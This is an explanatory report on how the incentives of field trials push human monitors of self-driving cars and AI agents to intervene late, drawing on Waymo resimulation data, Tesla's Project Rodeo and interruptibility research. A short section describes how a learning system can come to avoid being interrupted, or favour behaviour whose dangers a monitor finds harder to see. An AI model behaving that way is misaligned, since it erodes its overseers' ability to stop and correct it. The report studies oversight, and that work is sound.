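# How the incentives of field testing can undermine human oversight of AI

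## What monitors do in field trials and why a trial may want them not to act

In a field trial, an organisation runs an unfinished system in real conditions to learn how well it works. Companies run field trials of self-driving cars on public roads and of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) in real offices. Since an unfinished system can do harm, the organisation usually assigns a monitor, a person who watches the system and can intervene by stopping it, overriding it or taking over. Interventions keep people safe, but they also cut short the behaviour the organisation wants to observe, so it can come to want fewer of them.

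Suppose a test car is driving itself along a city street when it begins to drift towards a cyclist. The safety driver, the monitor who sits at the wheel, sees this and can brake now. If she does, the cyclist will be safe, and the engineers who read the record will learn that the car drifted and that she stopped it. But they most want to know whether the car would have corrected itself a moment later. They will find out if she waits, but the car may hit the cyclist.

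Something similar happened in San Francisco. The cycling news site road.cc described a video in which a Tesla running a test version of the company's Full Self-Driving software suddenly veered towards a cyclist, and the driver had to grab the wheel. The driver, a customer trying out the software and not an employee, later insisted that "it wouldn't have hit him". Nobody can check that claim, because the driver intervened before the outcome could occur. Statisticians call it censoring when an outcome is lost because observation ended too early. Engineers can try to estimate what would have happened without the intervention by replaying the recorded situation in a simulator, which is called resimulation. If that review finds that the car would have steered clear, the intervention was precautionary, meaning that it wasn't needed to prevent harm, though the driver could not have known that at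 the time.

Test managers differ on how to resolve the conflict between letting the car run and keeping it safe. In Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles* (November 2018), Peter Rander, president of the self-driving company Argo AI, said that "we want the car to experience life" but that it had to do so responsibly, and that bad things would happen if drivers let it get too close. Argo's policy on retaking control was "no heroes". For *Work with AI and Work for AI*, Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight Chinese companies. One said that his employer wanted drivers to be "less sensitive to takeovers" so that engineers could see how the car reacted. Another had a manager who insisted that drivers take over promptly and never probe the car's limits.

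### What a field trial can show

Automated vehicles normally reach public roads late in testing. The UK government's *Code of Practice* for trials of these vehicles (November 2023 version) tells companies to start with bench tests and simulation, then use a closed track or private road, and only then test on public roads. For a robotaxi company, the last step is to remove the monitor from the car. Uber, the carmaker Lucid and the self-driving startup Nuro took that step in the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2026, according to *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (Moon, 2026). Before that, according to *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026), they spent about a year on the road with safety drivers, and Nuro then ran the cars empty on a closed course in Las Vegas, alongside large-scale simulation.

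Simulation alone would be cheaper and would endanger nobody, but a simulator reproduces only what its builders have modelled. *Paving the Roadway for Safety of Automated Vehicles* (2017), an empirical study of testing problems, lists virtual testing and sensor modelling among the major challenges. A closed track allows tests with real sensors and tyres, but the pedestrians follow a script, so the track tests only situations that somebody has thought of beforehand. On a public road, strangers also create situations that nobody planned. Field evidence is especially important for systems built with machine learning, because it rules out most of the established ways of showing that a design is sound before anyone uses it, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

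Demonstrating safety by driving takes a very large number of miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car which met its likely safety targets might cause a death about once in ten billion miles, a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. In the classical statistical test, 95% confidence in such a rate means that a worse car would have had at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a death. If every mile carries the same independent chance *p* of a fatal crash, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. For *p* = 10⁻¹⁰, that is 30 billion miles. Waymo, the self-driving company that began at Google, had driven a little over 20 million when Zhao and colleagues wrote. The method they propose requires fewer miles because it takes into account what engineers already know from design and verification, though they concede that some targets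 will stay too high to verify in practice.

Testers therefore want long runs. A mile without an accident is also weaker evidence of a car's safety if a monitor may have prevented one. InsideEVs made this point about Tesla when more than 60,000 customers were testing its software on public roads. The site knew of no major accidents, and it attributed this partly to drivers repeatedly intervening. Such a record reflects the car and driver together, so it is weak evidence about the car alone.

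Why accept the loss and put a person there at all? Partly because the person makes up for parts that nobody has yet proved reliable. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024) describes a project in which marshals beside the track could halt a prototype at once by radio, and treats such measures as a partial substitute for dependable components. On a public road there is also the cyclist, who never agreed to take part. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Consumer Reports that other road users near a test vehicle "have not consented to take on this risk". The law in Britain reflects this. A company may hold a trial on public roads only if a driver, in the vehicle or outside it, is "ready, able, and willing" to resume control. (The update history of the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019) records a revision of June 2026 that simplified and clarified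 the safety driver requirements.)

### Who the monitors are

Safety drivers do the most physical form of monitoring. Axios described drivers with their fingers lightly cupped around the wheel and a foot hovering over the pedals, often with a colleague alongside who watched the car's software on a laptop and annotated the drive. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), an industry guideline, states that the driver's "sole responsibility" is to ensure safe operation. But the drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed had to weigh safety against the quality of the data, because engineers used the record of each takeover to find defects.

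A disengagement occurs whenever a test vehicle switches out of self-driving mode, whether the person or the system started the switch. The word's usage varies, which matters when companies compare figures. California's testing rules cover only switches that follow a detected failure or that safe operation requires. In everyday speech, engineers also include switches at the end of a planned test or for the driver's rest break, so the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium avoids the word.

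In a clinical trial, the monitor is often a data monitoring committee, a group independent of the trial's sponsor that sees interim results and can recommend stopping. It usually works with a stopping rule, set before the trial starts, for which results will end or pause the trial. Its members have days or weeks to think, compared with a second or less for a safety driver. They face a similar choice, though, because stopping early can protect the patients in the trial but leave doctors less certain about what the drug does.

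The newest kind of monitor oversees an AI agent from a screen. When a company tries out an agent on real work, a person may have to approve certain actions before the agent takes them, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and may be able to interrupt it at any point. An agent that needs approval waits if the monitor does nothing, whereas a car keeps going if its safety driver does nothing. A person who approves an agent's actions can therefore give in to pressure by approving one.

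### Not noticing and holding back

If the safety driver in the cyclist example brakes too late, that is a missed intervention, meaning that the monitor should have intervened but did so too late or not at all. A bystander could not tell which of two quite different explanations was correct.

A safety driver may fail to act because she hasn't noticed the problem. Automation complacency is the decline in a person's attention while watching a system that rarely fails, and it gets worse as the system improves. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) makes the point that a maturing system is harder for a person to supervise safely. To counter this, an industry consortium's guideline recommends a 15-minute break for every two hours of automated driving, a ban on personal phones, and equipment that records whether the driver is alert.

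Or she may have noticed the problem and held back. A suppressed intervention is a missed intervention in which the monitor saw the problem but did not act because acting would have had unwelcome consequences for her, such as a complaint from a manager, a spoiled test run or a worse figure in the weekly report. Let *H* be how bad she considers the harm and *C* how bad she considers the consequences of intervening. If braking always prevents the harm, she does best to brake once the chance of harm exceeds *C*/*H*, her intervention threshold. If she counts a collision as a thousand times worse than a needless stop, she brakes at one chance in a thousand. If her manager starts to question every needless stop, and stopping becomes five times worse for her, she waits until the chance is one in two hundred, even though she is watching just as closely.

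Drivers don't calculate this while driving, and some pressures encourage them to act. Accidents were the most important item in the appraisals described to Chu and colleagues, and eight of the 26 drivers said that an accident could bring punishment or dismissal, which raises *H*. The drivers also said that they ignored company guidance and acted on instinct in an emergency, but followed the guidance when the risk seemed low. This can still be dangerous, because a slow drift towards a cyclist looks low-risk when it starts.

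Telling whether a driver missed a hazard or held back from intervening takes more than one kind of evidence. Video of the driver is enough in the clearest cases, because a driver who is looking at her phone is not holding back. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that the safety driver in the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Arizona was distracted by her phone until half a second before the impact. Video is less conclusive when a driver faces the hazard and keeps her hands still, because people can look at something without noticing it.

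Vehicle logs can show when drivers intervened. The British code recommends recording data at least ten times a second, including steering, braking and the time of every intervention. But an intervention that never happened leaves no entry, so patterns across many logs are more useful than single entries. If drivers begin to intervene later just after a manager gives a new instruction, while the software and routes stay the same, suppression is the more likely explanation.

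Interviews are the only direct way to learn why a driver did not intervene, since a camera cannot record the driver's reasons. One driver told Chu and colleagues that when the car behaved strangely and no other cars were around, they had occasionally held back on purpose to see what it would do. But interviews depend on what drivers are willing to admit. Few of the 26 drivers said that their attention faded, and the researchers did not rule out that some had kept quiet about lapses because the work was sensitive.

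The rest of this report is mainly about suppression. The British requirement is that a test driver be "ready", "able" and "willing", and the industry has worked hardest on the first two, most recently with SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026), a credential from the engineering standards body. Training and cameras do little for an alert driver who has learned to wait before intervening. Her willingness to intervene depends largely on the people who run the trial.

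### Four routes from the trial to the monitor

A trial's need for uninterrupted runs can weaken oversight in four ways. They often occur together.

- Managers can tell monitors to wait, or criticise them afterwards for acting too soon. Tesla's test drivers have described pressure of this kind, as did the Chinese driver whose employer wanted fewer takeovers. Some instruction is unavoidable. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020) expects managers to explain their organisation's testing rules to drivers, and a rule about when to take over can push in either direction.

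- The measure of progress can reward restraint even if no manager mentions it. A common measure is miles per intervention, the miles driven in self-driving mode divided by the number of interventions. A car that covers 10,000 miles with ten interventions scores 1,000. If the driver holds back on five of those occasions and is lucky each time, the same car scores 2,000. Zhao and colleagues argue on statistical grounds that nobody should base a safety claim on the trend in disengagements, and this is a further reason for caution.

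- The organisation can cut staff and automatic safeguards. The consortium recommends at least two people aboard during early testing, so that the driver can concentrate on safety. Taking one of them out yields more miles for the same payroll, and switching off automatic emergency braking removes another source of interruptions. Uber had done both in Arizona by the time of the fatal crash. Cuts like these mainly make problems harder to notice or leave nothing to catch the monitor's mistake, so they can do damage even where every driver is willing to act.

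- Monitors may themselves want the trial to succeed. Many of the drivers in China took the job out of enthusiasm for the technology, and one spoke of the satisfaction of seeing a fault disappear a few days after reporting it. The consortium advises companies to choose people who are interested in new technology but "not naively confident" in it. The wish does not depend on an employer. The Tesla customer in San Francisco did grab the wheel, and then asked, "are we gonna have to cut that?"

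## What a trial loses when a person intervenes, and what can be recovered

When a safety driver takes over from a test car, the engineers don't see what the car would have done in the next few seconds. How much this matters depends on what they wanted to learn. An engineer estimating how often the car would crash by itself needs to know whether it would have crashed this time. An engineer trying to fix the fault may have lost very little, because the log shows what the car was doing when the driver became worried.

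### How many miles a safety claim needs

The case for leaving the car alone starts from the rarity of serious crashes. The rule of about 3/*p* miles for 95% confidence comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that a car with a death rate of *p* per mile drives *n* miles without a death, equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*). When *p* is tiny, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which leaves

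*n* = −ln(0.05)/*p* ≈ 3/*p*.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this zero-failure formula to American roads. 32,719 people died on those roads in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 2.996, the more exact value of −ln(0.05), by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 test cars would need about 12.5 years to drive that far, even if it ran day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

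The figure assumes that nobody dies during the test. After one death, a company would need about 435 million miles to show that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers, because a car at the human rate could then pass with either one fatal crash or none. Estimating the death rate itself takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate accurate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and ordinary crashes require fewer miles because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, the formula gives 3.9 million and 1.6 million miles.

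The method of Zhao and colleagues can reduce these distances considerably by taking into account what engineers already know. In one of their examples, a company is 90% confident, before any road test, that its car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. To reach 95% confidence, the road test has to raise the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, which is slightly more than double. Zhao and colleagues make the most cautious assumption about the remaining 10%, which is that a car that misses the target is only just worse than a human driver and therefore hard to tell from a good one. Even so, 69 million miles without a death are enough. A company that starts with only 10% confidence has to multiply its odds by 171, and needs 476 million miles. The shorter distance is therefore justified only to the extent that the initial confidence is.

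Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Being very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million doesn't mean the company has nearly proved its claim about deaths, because their benchmark covers every kind of motor vehicle on every kind of American road, while Waymo compares itself with human drivers on surface streets in its own cities. Waymo still considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result on deaths, and does not report them separately.

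The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reports a similar reduction of 81% across about 50 million driverless miles.

Nobody sat at the wheel during those miles, so the record shows only how the car drove. But a company can collect driverless miles only after it has removed its safety drivers, and some of the evidence for removing them has to come from miles in which a person could intervene.

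### Interventions come at the riskiest moments

The zero-failure formula can count miles from many separate drives. If every mile carries the same independent risk, a thousand drives of 100 miles provide as much evidence as a single drive of 100,000 miles. (Real software can have faults that appear only after hours of operation, such as a slow memory leak, and short drives would miss those.) But the formula does require that drives end for reasons unrelated to danger.

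Many test drives end for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a driver's shift finishing or the battery running low. Engineers can still divide the number of collisions by the miles driven and get the right rate on average, because the missing miles would have been no more dangerous than the recorded ones. But a safety driver takes over when she thinks a crash may be coming, so the stretches she removes from the test are the riskiest. Statisticians call this informative censoring. It makes the car look safer than it is, much as a drug can look better than it is if the patients who are doing badly withdraw from the trial.

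Suppose a company's cars drive 1,000,000 miles, with 2 collisions and 50 interventions. The rate for the car and its driver together is 2 collisions per million miles. The rate for the car alone could be anywhere from 2, if none of the interventions prevented a collision, to 52, if all of them did. If engineers then replay all 50 situations in a simulator and find that 8 would have ended in a collision, their estimate for the car alone is 2 + 8 = 10 per million miles, five times the recorded rate.

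Even if the simulator never errs, ten events are so few that the company can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is between about 5 and 18 per million miles. The interventions don't cause this uncertainty, and the company can reduce it only by driving more miles.

A manager who sees the range from 2 to 52 might want drivers to intervene less, since every intervention widens it by one. If the drivers had held back in 25 of the 50 cases, chosen at random, the company would now know how those 25 ended, but it should also have expected four of them to end in real collisions. The loss of distance is trivial. If a driver keeps control for two miles after each intervention, 50 interventions remove 100 miles out of a million, and the company can plan to drive 100 more.

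The example assumes that the company knows which interventions to examine. In practice, its records also contain drivers' mistakes, which Zhao and colleagues treat as noise. A false positive is a precautionary intervention, as when a driver doubts that the car can handle an unfamiliar traffic pattern or merely finds the ride uncomfortable. A false negative is a dangerous situation that neither the car nor the driver recognises, but that luckily causes no harm.

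A false negative of this kind doesn't distort the collision count, because nobody intervened and the record correctly shows no collision. But the engineers lose a warning about a fault. False positives do no lasting damage if somebody reviews them, but they do harm when a company uses the raw number of disengagements as a measure of danger.

More data will not average this noise away, because the driver's behavior changes as the software improves. Better software brings automation complacency, and Zhao and colleagues expect drivers also to trust the car more, which makes them slower to believe that it needs help. Disengagements can therefore become rarer because the car has improved, because the driver has become worse at supervising it, or both, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

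### Replaying what the driver prevented

According to Fortune (2016), human drivers had kept Google's self-driving cars from causing an accident 13 times by April 2016. To produce that number, somebody had to work out afterwards what the car would have done without the intervention, a practice that Kalra and Paddock also describe. An intervention therefore does not simply destroy the data.

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues at Waymo (2020) later published the method and its results in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. The paper covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all driven in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel. For each disengagement, Waymo loaded the car's sensor recordings into a simulator, along with its position, speed and acceleration just before the switch, and ran the self-driving software from that point. The simulator compared the software's path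 with the recorded paths of everyone else on the road. If the software's path never overlapped with any of them, Waymo counted no contact.

An overlap in the simulation did not prove that a collision would have happened, because other people might have reacted differently to a different manoeuvre. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that starts to slow for a pedestrian who has no intention of crossing. The operator takes over and resumes speed, so the vehicle behind never has to brake. If the simulated car keeps slowing while the vehicle behind follows its recorded path, the two will collide, though a real driver would probably have braked. In such cases Waymo replaced the recorded path with a model of how people try to avoid collisions, including how long they take to respond and how hard they can brake or swerve. Waymo then checked again for contact.

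Waymo ran the version of the software that had been driving at the time. Engineers had since studied these disengagements to improve the software, so testing the latest version on them could have been misleading.

The results of Schwall and colleagues, by severity, were as follows.

| Expected severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Some chance of injury, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 |
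| Some chance of injury, airbag deployed in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The cars actually touched something 20 times, or 3.3 times per million miles. In two of those cases the operator had already taken over and, in simulation, the contact was worse without the takeover, so Waymo counted both as simulated. The estimated rate for the cars without operator intervention was 7.7 contacts per million miles. Without the simulations, Waymo would have understated that rate by more than half and missed the most severe event, a simulated crash with a car that turned left across the Waymo vehicle's path.

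Resimulation also separated the few dangerous interventions from the many harmless ones. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact, which implies a total of more than 27,000 disengagements. Most were routine, since Waymo counts every switch out of self-driving mode and says only a tiny fraction had to do with safety. Still, without resimulation, anyone who had to treat each one as a possible collision could have said only that the number of contacts was between 20 and more than 27,000.

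Some of the interventions revealed a recurring weakness. In four cases, the car was slowing for a right turn with its signal on when another driver tried to pass it on the right. The operator took over each time. In simulations without the takeover, the car went ahead with the turn and made contact with the other vehicle in all four cases. Waymo learned of this weakness without a real collision. It adds disengagements to a library of test situations so engineers can test every later version of the software on them.

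These estimates deserve some caution, and Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive. The models of human behaviour are proprietary to Waymo, and each gives a single response to a given situation, whereas real people vary. In one case, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo vehicle's lane at night. The simulated Waymo vehicle braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour. The simulation assumed that the other driver was too drunk or tired to swerve. A different assumption would have removed this event, one of the eight most severe, from the table.

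The procedure, as the team describes it, is also biased, because Waymo applied its models of human reactions only where the first comparison had found an overlap. This second step could remove a contact but not add one. Yet people on the road had been reacting to what the human operator did, and some who avoided her might have failed to avoid the car had it been driving itself, particularly if they were distracted. The true number of contacts could therefore be higher than 47, though the published data don't show by how much.

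The obvious way to check a simulator's predictions is to take the driver out and see whether the predictions hold. In 2020 that was barely possible, because Waymo had driven only 65,000 miles without an operator. At a rate of 7.7 contacts per million miles, that distance would produce half a contact on average, and there was one. That result was consistent with the prediction, but it would have been consistent with almost any prediction.

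Brad Templeton, a commentator on self-driving cars, wrote in *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* (2022) that the "more sophisticated teams" rebuild the situation in a simulator after a driver takes over. He suggested classifying disengagements by what the simulator shows, to separate dangerous acts that would have led to contact from cases where the driver's concern was misplaced. But he doubted that companies would all measure the same way unless somebody audited them.

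### Learning from the correction

An intervention also shows the engineers what a competent person did next, and they can train the software on it.

In imitation learning, software learns to copy recordings of people doing a task. Recordings of good drivers, for example, seldom show how to get out of trouble, because good drivers seldom get into it. When the software makes a small error, it enters a situation that the recordings don't cover and makes a larger error. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell showed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011) that the total error can grow with the square of the length of the run.

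Ross and colleagues' remedy was DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The software drives, and an expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached. The engineers add her answers to the training data, retrain the software and repeat. Under suitable conditions, the total error then grows only in proportion to the length of the run. In a kart-racing video game, the software no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds of DAgger, while software trained by ordinary imitation did not improve when given more laps to copy.

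DAgger in this form is poorly suited to a real car. The expert has to show how she would steer while the software is steering, and people steer badly when the wheel has no effect. The software may also crash the car. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2019) therefore lets the expert decide when to take over (HG stands for "human-gated"). The software drives until she thinks it is becoming unsafe, then she takes full control and brings the car back to a safe position. The method adds only her driving during these recoveries to the training data. It performed better than both ordinary imitation and the original DAgger in a simulator and on a real car.

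The expert in HG-DAgger does nearly the same job as a safety driver. Kelly and colleagues also measured how uncertain the software was each time she took over, and used these measurements to set a limit on uncertainty beyond which they would not trust it. A driver who delays taking over because her employer dislikes interventions would distort that limit, making the software appear trustworthy in situations where she had already lost confidence in it.

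More recent work combines corrections with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and learns from rewards. Luo, Xu and colleagues, in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025), trained robot arms on delicate jobs such as assembling parts while a person watched and stepped in when needed. After one to two and a half hours of practice on a task, the arms succeeded almost every time. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as arms trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast. The person needed to step in less often as training went on.

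The robotics company Physical Intelligence took a similar approach in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025). A VLA, or vision-language-action model, turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The company trained its model on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections by people who took over during those attempts. On some of the hardest tasks, the robots did more than twice as much work per hour and failed roughly half as often.

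Neither result shows how much the corrections alone contributed, because the robots also learned from their own successes and failures. A car on a public road can't practise as freely as a robot arm, which can drop a part a hundred times and do little harm. But these projects are evidence against the idea that a run is wasted once a person has stepped in. The people who ran them wanted the interventions and designed the robots' training around them.

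### When interruptions bias what a system learns

Training on interrupted runs is also risky, because a system that learns from rewards may start avoiding whatever tends to get it interrupted, even when the interruptions had nothing to do with the quality of its work.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or go outside and carry boxes in, which is the more valuable job. It often rains, and when it does, a person stops the robot and brings it back inside. Suppose carrying a box earns 10 points, sorting one earns 6, and rain interrupts half of the trips outside, which then earn nothing. The robot averages 5 points per trip, so it learns to stay in. Its owner wanted it to keep preferring the outdoor job and to accept being stopped when it rained.

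Whether the robot picks up this bias depends on how its learning algorithm handles the step after each action. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much reward will eventually follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, both move the estimate towards the reward *r* just received plus the discounted value of what comes next, but they value the next step differently:

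- Q-learning uses *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), the value of the best action available in the new situation *s*′.
- Sarsa uses *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action that actually followed.

(The discount factor γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less.)

Suppose a person forces the robot back inside just after it has gone out. Sarsa counts the forced return as a result of going outside, and lowers its estimate of that action's value. Q-learning values going outside by the best thing the robot could have done there, so the forced return does not lower its estimate. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is "safely interruptible", which roughly means that in the long run it learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but a small change makes it so: the algorithm replaces the action the person forced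 with one the robot would have chosen for itself.

The proof requires the robot to keep trying every action in every situation indefinitely, a condition that matters a great deal for field trials. Interruptions therefore can't be certain from the start, and may only approach certainty gradually as the robot learns. If a person always stops the robot at the same doorway, the robot never learns what lies beyond it, and no algorithm can supply the missing experience. For a test car, the missing experience includes the collisions that its driver prevents.

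Engineers can also reintroduce the bias through the reward. If they deduct points for every intervention, Q-learning will favour behaviour that makes the monitor intervene less, just as Sarsa would. That behaviour might be safer driving, or it might be driving whose dangers are harder for the monitor to see.

### What stays lost

No method can recover what would have happened without the intervention. If the car recorded enough data, a replay of the Tesla incident in San Francisco could show the path the software had planned, but not whether the cyclist would have swerved, or in which direction. Waymo's simulations are credible partly because they cover only a few seconds after the driver takes over. The longer a simulation runs past the last recorded moment, the more its result depends on models of how other people behave.

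Training on corrections doesn't fill this gap, because a correction records what the person did but not whether the system would have recovered unaided. A company can therefore have excellent data for improving its car without knowing how dangerous the car was before the improvement. It needs resimulation, or miles without a driver, to find that out.

A company can avoid most of the other losses if it records the sensor data, keeps the version of the software that was running, and pays people to review interventions, even though most turn out to be harmless. If it does none of this, an intervention leaves it with little more than a log entry. Having drivers wait longer before they intervene would not fix that, because the fault lies in the company's record-keeping.

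Waiting to intervene produces some information, because each extra second of real driving is a second that engineers don't have to estimate in a simulator. This part of Tesla engineers' case for late intervention is sound. Waiting provides the most information when nobody can tell whether the car is about to correct itself, which is also when it is most dangerous to the people nearby. But engineers can usually get this information after the driver intervenes by staging the situation on a closed track, where they can put a dummy on a bicycle and let the car carry on.

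## How instructions and job pressure delay intervention

Engineers who want the car to drive itself for a few more seconds can make early takeovers unpleasant for the safety driver, without ordering anyone to risk a crash. A simple model shows how much difference this can make, and drivers at Tesla and several Chinese companies have described such pressure.

### The intervention threshold

A monitor's intervention threshold depends on *K*, what intervening would cost her (the *C* of the earlier cyclist example), and *H*, what an accident would cost her. If the chance of harm is *p*, waiting has an expected cost of *pH*. As long as intervening always prevents the accident, she does best to intervene once

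*p* > *K*/*H*.

Only the ratio matters, so the units can be anything. If *K* is 1 and *H* is 1,000, her threshold is 0.1%. If her supervisor then starts criticising her for taking over too early and *K* rises to 20, her threshold rises to 2%.

A higher threshold also means a later response, because the chance of harm usually grows as a hazard develops. Suppose a car is travelling at 40 mph, or about 18 metres per second, towards a parked lorry 70 metres ahead. The driver puts the chance that the car will fail to brake at 0.1%, and her estimate doubles every half-second. With the lower threshold, she reacts at once. If she needs a second to get her foot down and then brakes hard (at 7 metres per second squared), she stops after about 41 metres. With the higher threshold, she waits a little over two seconds more, and the car covers another 39 metres. She has 31 metres left and needs 41, so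 she hits the lorry at about 26 mph.

The car could still have stopped itself when she decided to act, because hard braking alone takes 23 metres and software needs much less than a second to react. Her estimate of 2% may therefore have been reasonable. The assumption that intervening always works was wrong. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake on its own can easily wait until it is too late for her to stop it.

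How long the criticism delays her depends on how quickly the danger grows. If a child runs out between parked cars, the chance of harm may jump from almost nothing to 50%. It passes 0.1% and 2% at the same instant, so she brakes at the same moment with either threshold. This fits Chu and colleagues' finding that safety drivers disregarded company guidance in emergencies. Pressure to wait causes harm when the danger grows more slowly and nothing is clearly wrong for the first few seconds.

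The model's most serious omission is harm to other people. *H* counts only the harm an accident would do to the monitor, and a driver who hits a cyclist is seldom hurt herself. Suppose an accident would do 50,000 units of harm in total, 1,000 of them to her, and intervening would do her 1 unit of harm. A threshold that took everyone into account would be a 0.002% chance of an accident. Hers is 0.1%, fifty times higher, even without counting any criticism she might face for intervening.

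Conscience and the law both narrow this gap. Most people would be horrified to injure a stranger, and Arizona prosecuted the operator of the Uber car in the fatal crash of 2018. But *K* can also be disproportionate. The company loses a little information when a driver takes over early, while the reprimand that follows may harm the driver much more than losing that information harms the company.

She also has to guess *p*, and her employer influences the guess. One driver told Chu and colleagues that an engineer had said a fault was fixed and had asked him to test the car, which then almost hit an obstacle. Another said engineers only roughly described what had changed in a new version of the software, so drivers didn't know when it might malfunction. A driver who believes a fault has been fixed will wait longer before taking over, even if nobody minds her doing so.

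### Project Rodeo

In October 2024 Business Insider published an investigation of Project Rodeo, a group of Tesla test drivers whose job was to push the company's Full Self-Driving and Autopilot software to its limits. The investigation drew on internal documents and interviews with nine current or former Project Rodeo drivers and three Autopilot engineers. Most of the twelve asked to remain anonymous. Braga (2024), in *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever*, summarised what they said.

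Project Rodeo consisted of smaller teams. Drivers on the "golden manual" team followed the rules of the road and used no driver assistance. Drivers on the "critical intervention" team let the software handle the whole drive and took over only to prevent a collision. The cars ran red lights and stop signs, crossed double yellow lines and broke speed limits on public roads. One former driver described running on adrenaline for an entire eight-hour shift.

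Tesla made waiting to intervene an explicit part of the critical intervention team's assignment. John Bernal, a former test driver and data analyst who spoke under his own name, said he was also explicitly trained to let the wheels touch the white line before he could slam on the brakes.

Supervisors also put pressure on drivers after the fact, by telling those who took over because a situation had become uncomfortable that they had done so too soon. In the model, this corresponds to the supervisor raising *K* with each conversation. Such feedback is weaker evidence than a written rule, because a supervisor may have meant only that a particular takeover was unnecessary. But a driver who hears it repeatedly is likely to conclude that they should generally wait longer before taking over.

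Bernal said that nobody told him to break the law on purpose to collect data, but that it was strongly implied. Drivers, even outside the critical intervention team, also felt they had to keep risky situations going, or sometimes create them, to keep their jobs. Braga's summary gives no case of Tesla dismissing a driver for taking over early, so the threat to their jobs may have been real or only perceived.

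Whether the pressure comes from an instruction or from a driver's own fear for her job makes little difference to her behaviour, because *K* is the harm she expects to suffer from intervening. Suppose she considers losing her job half as bad as an accident, or 500 units. If she believes that each early takeover adds a 4% chance of dismissal, this adds 20 to *K*. The distinction matters more to a company that wants to fix the problem. It can withdraw an instruction quickly, but drivers who have concluded for themselves that early takeovers endanger their careers will need to see many go unpunished before they change their minds.

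In one incident in Braga's account, a former tester was driving with his trainer when the car lunged towards a cyclist, who jumped off his bike in terror. The tester stamped on the brakes, and the car came within about three feet of the man. The trainer called the late reaction "perfect" and said it was what the company wanted.

It isn't clear that the tester had chosen to wait. He said that braking was all he could do, which sounds more as if he was taken by surprise. If so, the praise is the more important part of the story, because it taught him to aim for a reaction he had probably experienced as a narrow escape. The praise also rested on the outcome, as if that proved the decision was right. The same reaction a few tenths of a second later could have put the cyclist in hospital, and the driver couldn't have known beforehand which would happen.

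None of the nine drivers interviewed had been in a crash related to the software. This is some evidence that such crashes were uncommon, since drivers who were willing to describe near misses might well have described collisions too. But the sample is very small. Even if 28% of all such drivers had been in a crash, a random sample of nine would include none of them about one time in twenty. These nine were not a random sample either, and drivers who had crashed may have had lawyers telling them not to talk. The interviews don't show whether Tesla's drivers were skilled at catching the car late or just lucky.

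### The case for waiting

The engineers had serious reasons for wanting drivers to intervene later. A former Autopilot engineer said the team wanted to know what had led the car to a decision. "If you keep intervening too early, we don't really get to the exact moment," the engineer said. If the driver takes over when the car only looks hesitant, the engineers may never learn whether it was about to make a mistake. They may also spend weeks correcting software that was working if they treat every such takeover as a failure.

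Another former Tesla engineer compared the car to a child on a bicycle, who never learns to ride if a parent holds on the whole time. This is a fair point about recovery, since a driver who always corrects the car when it drifts can't find out whether it would have corrected itself.

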